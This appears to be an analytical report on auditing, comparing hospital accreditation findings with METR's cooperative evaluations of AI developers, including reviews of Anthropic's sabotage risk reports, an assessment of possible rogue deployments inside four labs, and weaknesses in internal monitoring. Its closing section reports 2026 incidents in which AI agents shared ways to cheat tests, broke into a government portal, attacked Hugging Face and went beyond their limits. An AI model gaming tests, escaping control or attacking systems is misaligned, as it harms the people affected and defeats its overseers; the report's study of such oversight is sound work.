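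The main one was that INPO could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, if a company ignored its reviewers. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment to the Commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO usually didn't need to involve the Commission, because each company knew that it might.

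This arrangement combines features of cooperative and compulsory audits. INPO's reviewers come from the industry and may understand a plant's problems better than a government inspector does. The regulator's legal powers give a company a reason to act on criticism it would rather ignore. The chemical association had no comparable backing, and its members knew that it had never expelled anyone for poor performance.

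The comparison cannot show how much of INPO's reported success came from the regulator, because the industries differed in other ways too. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited the economic competition between them, so an operator had less to gain from cutting corners. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a voluntary programme probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual firms and either impose sanctions or publish what they find. These outsiders could be a regulator, independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press.

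Responsible Care later moved some way in this direction. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He adds that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

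## When the two kinds of audit are compared directly, which finds more?

The studies of voluntary programmes had to compare different firms, but American hospitals allow a fairer comparison. For years, government surveyors inspected some hospitals within 60 days after a private auditor had done so, and officials compared the two sets of findings.

### Two surveys of the same hospital

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its safety conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and fire protection. A hospital can ask a state agency to check that it complies, or earn accreditation from a private body. Most choose the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredited 82% of Medicare hospitals in 2002, according to GAO's *Medicare* (2004).

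Accreditation counts as a cooperative audit because a hospital can decline it and have the state inspect it instead. But a hospital that declines both gets no Medicare money, so accreditation also resembles the mandated private audits in Gujarat. The Joint Commission, the accreditor, also isn't independent of the industry. In 2004, hospital, medical and dental associations chose 21 of its 29 board members.

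The second survey counts as a compulsory audit. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, selects accredited hospitals and sends in state surveyors, who don't know what the accreditor found. If they find a serious deficiency, CMS can stop treating the hospital's accreditation as proof of compliance. If the hospital then fails to correct the problem, it can lose its place in Medicare.

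A deficiency is "serious" if it substantially limits a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or endangers patients. When state surveyors reported a serious deficiency that the accreditor had not, CMS staff considered whether it had probably existed when the accreditor visited. They also met with the Joint Commission to hear its objections. These steps should have excluded most problems that arose between the two visits.

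GAO analysed the results for 500 hospitals from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State surveyors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, or 31%. The Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies at 123 of those 157 hospitals. It had missed 167 of the 241 individual deficiencies, or 69%.

The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, replied that the same hospitals complied with 98% of Medicare's requirements (American Medical News, 2004). GAO's own report confirms this. The 241 deficiencies were about 2% of the roughly 11,000 conditions that state surveyors had checked across the 500 hospitals.

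But the 98% is high because the hospitals met nearly all of the conditions. An accreditor that approved every hospital without visiting would also be right about 98% of the conditions. An audit is valuable for finding the deficiencies in the other 2%, and the Joint Commission missed 69% of those.

### Fire exits and drug errors

The accreditor's misses matter more because they were not mostly faults in paperwork. The largest group, 87 of the 167, concerned hospital buildings, mainly fire safety. At one hospital in Alabama, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had carried out the required annual inspections of the fire alarm and extinguishers. An uninspected extinguisher may still work, so part of this is a fault in record-keeping, but the unlit exits are a physical hazard.

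The other 80 concerned patient care. At a Texas hospital, the Joint Commission missed failures to prepare and administer drugs as the law required, poor supervision of nurses who were not on the hospital's staff, and nursing that fell below accepted standards. State surveyors found 134 patient-care deficiencies in all, including 17 in nursing, 15 in infection control and 14 in pharmacies.

The Joint Commission found 40% of the care deficiencies but 19% of the building deficiencies. The two teams' methods help explain the difference. State agencies generally surveyed fire safety separately, while the Joint Commission relied on the hospital's own assessment, a tour of the building and whatever its surveyors noticed during the rest of their visit.

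The Joint Commission had also adopted a rule that kept some known faults out of its findings. From 1995, hospitals assessed their own compliance with the fire code and drew up plans to correct the faults they found. If a hospital was keeping to its plan, surveyors did not record the outstanding faults as deficiencies. Some of the 87 "misses" may therefore be faults that the hospital had already disclosed to the Joint Commission, though GAO does not say how many. A broken alarm endangers patients whether or not the accreditor knows about it, but the distinction matters for improving the audit, because better-trained surveyors would help only with the faults that went unnoticed.

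CMS recommended in 2002 that hospitals use qualified people, such as fire marshals or architects, for these self-assessments. The Joint Commission disagreed, saying its more general requirement was enough, and CMS had no power to force a change. By 2004, the Joint Commission was working with a society of hospital engineers on a way for experts to review the self-assessments before its surveyors arrived.

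GAO compared two sets of findings and did not track what happened to patients afterwards, so the figures do not show that patients fared worse at the 123 hospitals.

### What the comparison leaves out

The state surveyors also missed problems, as GAO acknowledged, and the differences between states suggest that they missed a lot. Surveyors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their surveys. In Florida and New York, the figure was below 10%, and in Louisiana it was zero. Each of these states had surveyed at least 15 hospitals. Surveyors in some states more likely looked harder or judged more strictly, though Louisiana's hospitals may have been unusually good.

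This also affects the accreditor's results. A miss counts only if the state reports a deficiency, so the Joint Commission had a perfect record in Louisiana. If CMS had sampled more from California and less from Florida, the accreditor would probably have looked worse without doing anything differently.

GAO also left out deficiencies that the Joint Commission found and the state did not, because nobody could tell whether the hospital had fixed the problem before the state surveyors came or the surveyors had missed it. The Joint Commission complained that the report gave it too little credit for problems that hospitals had corrected in time.

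Because of this omission, the study can't establish which kind of survey finds more overall. Suppose a state team finds 30 deficiencies at a group of hospitals and the accreditor finds only nine of them, missing 70%. If the accreditor also finds 31 deficiencies that the state team missed, its total is 40, ten more than the state's, and the state team has missed 78% of the accreditor's findings.

The overlap can still be used to estimate how much the accreditor detects. The Joint Commission found 74 of the 241 deficiencies that the state surveyors reported, or 31%. If it was no more likely to find the deficiencies they reported than the ones they missed, then 31% is also an estimate of the share of all serious deficiencies that it detected. The true share is probably lower, because both teams are more likely to notice glaring problems than subtle ones. But if the state surveyors called some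 deficiencies serious when they were not, the Joint Commission was right to leave those out, and 31% understates how much it detected.

CMS had no written procedure for selecting the hospitals in the sample, and some were more likely to be selected than others. GAO therefore warned against applying the percentages to every hospital that the Joint Commission accredited.

### The same pattern two decades later

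CMS extended these checks to other accreditors and other kinds of health care, and its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives the latest results. The table compares them with GAO's. The last column is the number of facilities where the accreditor missed something, divided by the number where the state found a serious deficiency.

| Facilities surveyed twice | Number | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed it | Share missed |
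|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2000–02 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% |
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 88% |
| Hospitals, October 2019 to March 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| Outpatient surgery centres, 2019 | 67 | 26 | 23 | 88% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Hospices, 2019 | 32 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The rise since 2002 does not prove that accreditors got worse. The current rules give no partial credit. If the state finds five serious deficiencies and the accreditor found only four of them, the whole survey counts as a miss. At each of the five psychiatric hospitals that state surveyors checked in fiscal year 2020, the Joint Commission had reported something comparable, but it still scored zero. CMS says accreditors sometimes grade problems too low, but that can't explain these misses, because a matching finding earns credit even if the accreditor graded it as minor.

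Fire safety no longer dominates the results either. In 2019 and 2020, accreditors missed a building deficiency in 27% of the hospital surveys and a health and safety deficiency in 25%, with some surveys counted in both figures.

CMS itself uses a different measure, the "disparity rate", which divides the misses by all the facilities surveyed, including those where the state found nothing:

disparity rate = facilities where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all facilities surveyed twice

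By this measure, hospital accreditors had a rate of 42% in 2019 and home health accreditors had a rate of 8%. But the accreditors missed deficiencies at 42 of 48 hospitals and seven of eight home health agencies, which is the same share. The home health rate was lower because state surveyors found few serious deficiencies at those agencies. CMS explains that the agencies treat people in their own homes, so they have no buildings to inspect.

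GAO had criticised the measure for this in 2004. At the time, an accreditor came under review if its rate reached 20%. GAO pointed out that an accreditor that missed all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 would score 18% and avoid review. CMS officials admitted that they had based the threshold on what they thought Congress would accept rather than on evidence.

The Joint Commission's rate was above 20% in all three years that GAO studied. Any other accreditor with a rate that high would have faced a review that could end its authority. But Congress had written the Joint Commission's role into law, so CMS could only make recommendations and report to Congress. The Joint Commission is now one of nine accreditors whose programmes need CMS approval.

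### Surprise, power, independence or standards?

State surveyors and accreditors differed in their people, their methods and the terms they worked under, and any of these differences could have produced the gap. In Gujarat, researchers could compare the same audit firms under two sets of terms, but here only indirect evidence can separate the effects of each difference.

Unannounced inspections have many supporters. In 2004, the Joint Commission announced its surveys in advance but planned to stop in 2006. One of its officials told GAO that unannounced surveys would be more likely to detect deficiencies, and the health department's inspector general also favoured them. State agencies already visited nursing homes without warning. However, GAO had no measurements to test these expectations.

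Advance notice is also a poor explanation for some of the misses. The Alabama hospital's fire alarm inspections were still overdue when the accreditor came, and the accreditor did not report the problem.

CMS policy now forbids notice, yet accreditors still missed most of the state's findings in 2019 and 2020. This suggests that notice wasn't the main cause, but it isn't conclusive because some accreditors ignored the policy. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) lists advance notice from accreditors among its reasons for new rules, but does not say how often they gave it. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that, under the new definition, a survey is unannounced only if the facility does not learn of it until the team arrives.

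Legal power probably did little to help the state surveyors detect problems. Neither GAO nor CMS attributes the accreditors' misses to hospitals keeping them out of a ward or withholding records, and anyone who walks through an exit at night can see that it has no lighting. By contrast, some companies refused the ICO, and evaluators negotiate over access to AI models. The hospital comparison therefore provides little evidence about audits in which the audited organisation controls what the auditor can see.

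Enforcement power matters more after the survey, once a failure is known. CMS found that some providers had kept their private accreditation even after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety.

The accreditors' independence is also in doubt because some sell advice to the facilities they accredit, including mock surveys that simulate the real one. A mock survey may lead a hospital to fix real problems, but it can also teach the hospital what this accreditor looks at. CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that the agency received 128 comments when it asked for views on this in 2018. About half, mainly from accreditors and the facilities that buy their advice, said there was no conflict of interest, and the other half said there was.

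CMS had also asked for evidence for or against its hypothesis that accreditors favored clients who bought their advice. It reports arguments on both sides but no comparison of clients with non-clients. So the conflict of interest exists in principle, but its effect on findings remains unmeasured. The new rule bars accreditors from running mock surveys before a facility's first accreditation survey and in the 12 months before a renewal, according to a CMS press release (2026).

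The two teams also applied different standards. The Joint Commission described its own as more comprehensive than Medicare's, and for part of the period it used a newer fire code than the state surveyors did. CMS took the different codes into account when deciding what counted as a miss, but conceded that they could explain some of the disagreement. More comprehensive standards could make an auditor worse at catching basic failures if its surveyors have to check more requirements in the same few days. The new rule requires every accreditor to adopt the wording of Medicare's conditions as its minimum.

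The evidence is more direct for method than for any other difference between the two kinds of audit, because the Joint Commission's record was worst on fire safety, where it started from the hospital's own account. PwC's reviews of Facebook had the same weakness. But method and independence are hard to separate, since an auditor that depends on its clients has a reason to prefer a method that relies on their accounts.

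### Auditors who know someone is watching

In 2004, the Joint Commission replaced its survey process with one in which surveyors choose current patients and retrace their paths through the hospital. For someone with a broken hip, they might go from the emergency department to the ward and the operating theatre, asking staff at each stage about the care the patient received. If they find a problem, they can check similar patients' records to see whether it is isolated.

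The Joint Commission tested the new process at 18 hospitals and concluded that it was better at finding quality problems. Five of the 18, or 28%, received conditional accreditation or a preliminary denial. Under the old process, 13 of 1,524 hospitals did in 2003, or under 1%.

GAO was unconvinced because the test could not show whether the new method found more problems or the surveyors were simply trying harder. An observer from the Joint Commission's head office had accompanied every surveyor, which had rarely happened under the old process. GAO had earlier found that state surveyors of nursing homes may work more attentively when federal surveyors are watching. The Joint Commission had also evaluated the results itself, and the hospitals had either volunteered or been picked by it. Volunteers might be expected to do better than average, though, which would make the high failure rate more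 impressive.

That objection now applies to the government's own checks. CMS suspended the repeat surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and has not resumed them. It is replacing them with direct observation, in which officials accompany an accreditor's team and score its work. CMS carried out 30 such observations in fiscal year 2019, paused to assess them, and restarted in fiscal year 2024. Under the new rule, which takes effect in June 2027, an accreditor with unacceptable scores must publish a plan to correct its performance.

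Direct observation spares the hospital a second full survey, and because both teams see the hospital at the same moment, they can't argue about whether a problem arose later. An observer can also see why a surveyor missed something, which is rarely clear from comparing two reports. But if surveyors try harder in front of an observer, the scores will overstate how well accreditors usually perform. Unobserved repeat surveys of even a small sample would help CMS detect this.

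Between 2017 and 2019, CMS graded accreditors on things like how promptly they sent letters and how accurately they updated a database. Average scores ran from 85% to 99%, and CMS retired most of the measures because the accreditors did so well. It later recognised that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged whether facilities complied with the rules.

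## What have cooperative audits of AI developers found?

The repeat surveys of American hospitals showed what private accreditors had missed. AI developers undergo no comparable surveys, so readers have to judge invited evaluators by what they reported, how the companies responded and how much the companies let the public see.

Most of the detailed record comes from METR. Besides tests of individual models, METR's *Featured Research* lists seven reviews and investigations from October 2025 to August 2026. Four examined Anthropic alone, two examined OpenAI, and one covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR published three more reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026.

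### Checking a company's own argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. In its first three reviews of these reports, METR assessed whether the evidence supported that argument. Unlike a hospital inspector, the evaluator starts from a case that the company has written.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had considered nine ways a model acting on its own aims could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a government. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low.

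METR read the unredacted report, a critique of it by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. It also interviewed key employees. Early on, it asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, but it could not publish the answers. Its follow-up questions included whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it.

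METR agreed that the risk was low. Its published review lists nine minor issues, which were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, and three significant ones, which each cast real doubt on a supporting claim. It lists no critical issues, defined as those likely to change the main conclusion.

METR raised 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version of its review. The published review has 12, about half as many, because Anthropic addressed many of the original issues by revising its report. Some of the 12 were new.

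Many of METR's objections were about Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had argued that users' ability to trick Opus 4 into misbehaving was a sign that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. It also thought Opus 4 might handle hour-long programming tasks reliably with a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think either point showed that the model was dangerous.

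Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. These were small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR judged the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. At METR's request, Anthropic also added a summary of some of the withheld information.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the equivalent report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, according to METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

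METR also pointed to some misbehaviour, none of it severe, that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more like it still undiscovered. This criticism is more serious than finding a gap in an argument, because it means that a test Anthropic relied on had failed to detect a problem. In the same month, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses in it.

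The third review was the harshest. In a section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (May 2026) did not think the section adequately supported this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

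METR could examine the survey closely because Anthropic had shared the questions, details of the follow-up with participants, an internal review, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's most important objection didn't require private information. Anthropic had asked whether AI could take over research completely and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed it up before then. Six months later, METR's main finding about Anthropic was a speed-up of this kind.

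METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic prepared for the section.

METR's March review also relied on evidence from after the release. METR would have been less confident about the risk if people had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was reasonable, but an evaluator advising on whether to release a model will not have it. These reviews came too late to stop Anthropic from releasing Opus 4.6, though they could improve its reasoning about its next model.

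### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, is the only one of these reviews based on internal access to several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

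METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one that was hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

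This finding concerns risk, and METR did not report that any such deployment had happened. It does suggest that none of the four companies' safeguards gave METR enough confidence to rule out a small deployment. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and its conclusion covers them as a group, so a regulator could not use it to decide which company to inspect first.

The terms gave METR more independence than before. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the private information METR could use in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

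But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved its private information for publication, so it could read what METR had written about it before deciding. In the invented example of 100 firms, the failing ones had to decide whether to take part before the auditor arrived. Seeing the findings first makes it much easier for a company to keep bad results from the public. All four named companies stayed in, but readers can't know whether any others withdrew.

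Companies could also redact or anonymise private details. METR told readers only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note to readers.

METR admitted that it held back some unflattering claims, but the admission looks milder in full than in the reader's comment quoted earlier. METR says it dropped claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, as any careful auditor would. This is still worrying because METR gives it as an example of how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. An evaluator with that need may demand stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, and readers can't check whether it did.

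### Was Anthropic moving twice as fast?

By the autumn of 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's August risk report. One small review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and say that none of their conclusions changed.

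The other was much bigger because it concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach this threshold when AI had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its internal AI development. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

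METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this access included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted.

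METR worked from records and conversations. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the score had risen in two periods:

acceleration = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

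The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. If Anthropic's normal pace was 12 points a year, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times normal. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and gains on those may not carry over to open-ended research.

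METR weighed this alongside evidence it could not publish and estimated a speed-up of about two times, though 1.3 or three would not have surprised it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

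Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, where they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. The staff had answered with little effort, and feeling 12 times as productive does not mean that the company develops models 12 times faster, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for a training run.

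### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic had published several estimates of its own before METR's assessment came out. The table compares them, with the newest last.

| Where the estimate appeared | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version, August 2026 | Significant, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The same report, private version | Just under 2, though possibly more |
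| Anthropic's technical document on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's technical document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's index calculation, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The last few figures are compatible. Infobae explains that METR's number was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Access to those models gave METR a stronger case that something had changed than the released models alone would have.

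Brinsa describes the private version of the August report as less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was slightly below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

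Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the public wording was not false, but it gave a firm answer to a question on which the company had doubts. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Only someone who had read both versions could have discovered this.

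In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. thezvi quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the assessment as her colleagues' work. She said that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

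The answer may depend on what counts towards the threshold. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, then by simple addition AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times. The total speed-up would just reach the threshold of two, while AI's contribution would fall slightly short. Neither figure is precise enough to establish whether the threshold was met.

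Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, its standing relative to its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

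His agreement is less of a concession than it might seem, because Anthropic was about to go public, and investors may well like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. The awkward part for Anthropic was that it might have crossed its own threshold without saying so.

### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

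Anthropic's redactions made some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see the index calculation and dispute its assumptions, but they can't do this for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up because, as Rodriguez notes, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. thezvi adds that the analysis of what might slow progress down was redacted too. METR had found no evidence of a serious obstacle over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident. An outside expert who knew of an obstacle would struggle to tell from the public version whether METR had overlooked it.

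McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would increase the risks by showing other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, because explaining why a company's research has sped up also helps others copy it. But the redactions protect the company's secrets from competitors too, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public must rely on METR's judgement "more than we consider ideal".

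Readers have lost much less to redactions in other reviews. In a comment on METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato lists what METR left out, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist. He says none of it affected the conclusions. METR's first review of Anthropic had only minor redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues' review had none.

So readers could see the least evidence from the review that had some of the deepest access. This may be partly because its subject, the speed of research, is more sensitive than a model's behaviour in tests. But an evaluator who sees more secrets will also have more material that a company wants to redact. Reuters' sources describe the same problem in the contract talks. One of them, quoted by CNA, said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's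 risks.

### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic changed its terms while METR was still working on the November assessment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for decisions it could not fully explain in public. Its solution is to let evaluators see the sensitive information and publish their conclusions about it. The table shows its three levels of access, as CNA describes them.

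| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second level |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, the design of the models or material covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. If lawyers run the company's internal investigation after an incident, the privilege exclusion may prevent the METR employees from reading the most useful account of what went wrong.

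Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices, and that any redactions must be narrowly defined. That would be a clear improvement on the terms of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. McCandlish says the November work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. The heavy redactions therefore don't show how the new terms will work. METR's favourable terms don't apply to evaluators on the first level, who still need permission to publish.

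The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's approved list rules out private interviews with anyone not on it.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, so it meets the financial standard more easily than Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic. Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, is due to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did until researchers took that choice away.

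### Weak reasoning or real failures?

Most of what METR found in Anthropic's risk reports was weak reasoning. One survey had too few people in it, one claim needed another experiment, and a sign of being easy to trick was mistaken for a sign of incompetence. These faults matter because Anthropic uses the reports' arguments to justify releasing its models, but METR still agreed each time that the risk was low. An unconvincing argument counts as a failure in this report only if it breaks a commitment or hides a safeguard that doesn't work.

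METR did find some safeguards that worked less well than they should have, which comes closer to a failure. Anthropic's behaviour tests had missed some minor misconduct by Opus 4.6, and its internal monitoring had weaknesses.

The best candidate for a breach is that Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold by July, in which case the company's plans for better security and monitoring were already due. METR called this plausible but did not say it had established it, and crossing the threshold would break a commitment only if the promised safeguards were not yet in place. METR did establish that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. This was hardly a scandal, but the company's own account had given readers a wrong impression on an important question, and an evaluator it had invited said so publicly.

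METR's main findings do not include any incident that a company had concealed, partly because of what METR set out to do. In its reviews of risk reports, it examined documents that Anthropic had written, much as PwC examined controls that Facebook had listed. METR was far tougher than PwC. It raised its own objections, asked for evidence the company had not offered and told the public when it disagreed. But it was still mainly checking the company's account, so it could easily have missed an incident that the company had left out.

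METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 led to a better document, but the government tests that Brundage and colleagues describe had a more direct effect on safety. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test models with the developers' agreement, and developers fixed the safety problems that the institutes found in their products.

METR's reviews also differ in who learned something new. In the first three, METR told Anthropic about flaws that its staff had apparently overlooked, and Anthropic revised its reports. In November, Anthropic already knew most of the facts, but the public did not. Informing the public is harder for a cooperative audit, and it happened here only because Anthropic let METR read the private version of its report and then publish the comparison.

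Anthropic may be unusually willing to be audited. Seven of the ten reviews and investigations that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026 examined Anthropic alone, so the record of cooperative audits is largely a record of one company. METR was able to criticise Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic wrote them and handed them over, so the number of criticisms does not show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors.

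Much less is known about developers that give evaluators little access. xAI was not among the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, although METR lists it among the companies that have provided access for its evaluations. When METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, it had no survey results to describe and no private report to compare with a public one.

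## Who first found the serious AI failures of 2026?

METR's main findings did not include an incident that a developer had concealed, but several serious incidents became known in 2026 in other ways. The table covers five that involved OpenAI's models. "Noticed first" means someone saw the activity, even if they did not yet know what was causing it.

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Had an audit flagged the weakness? |
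|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used a German wiki to share ways of cheating on tests | 24 May to 2 July | A volunteer moderator, who took it for spam | Early September | None known |
| An agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review of its records | 24 September | None known |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Only a general warning in May |
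| A model attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, a security firm | Before 29 July | Irregular | By 4 August | It arose in the evaluator's own test |
| Models went beyond their limits in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | From 25 July | The institute | By 4 August | It arose in the evaluator's own test |

METR warned in general terms, in its *Frontier Risk Report*, that a small rogue deployment was plausible. The warning did not identify which system OpenAI should fix, and METR's assessment had ended in March, before any of these incidents. According to OpenAI, the first known misuse of the internal service through which its agents later escaped was on 20 April.

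### Hugging Face saw the attack, but OpenAI had seen the warning signs

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that its own monitoring had flagged the intrusion. The company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model the agents ran on.

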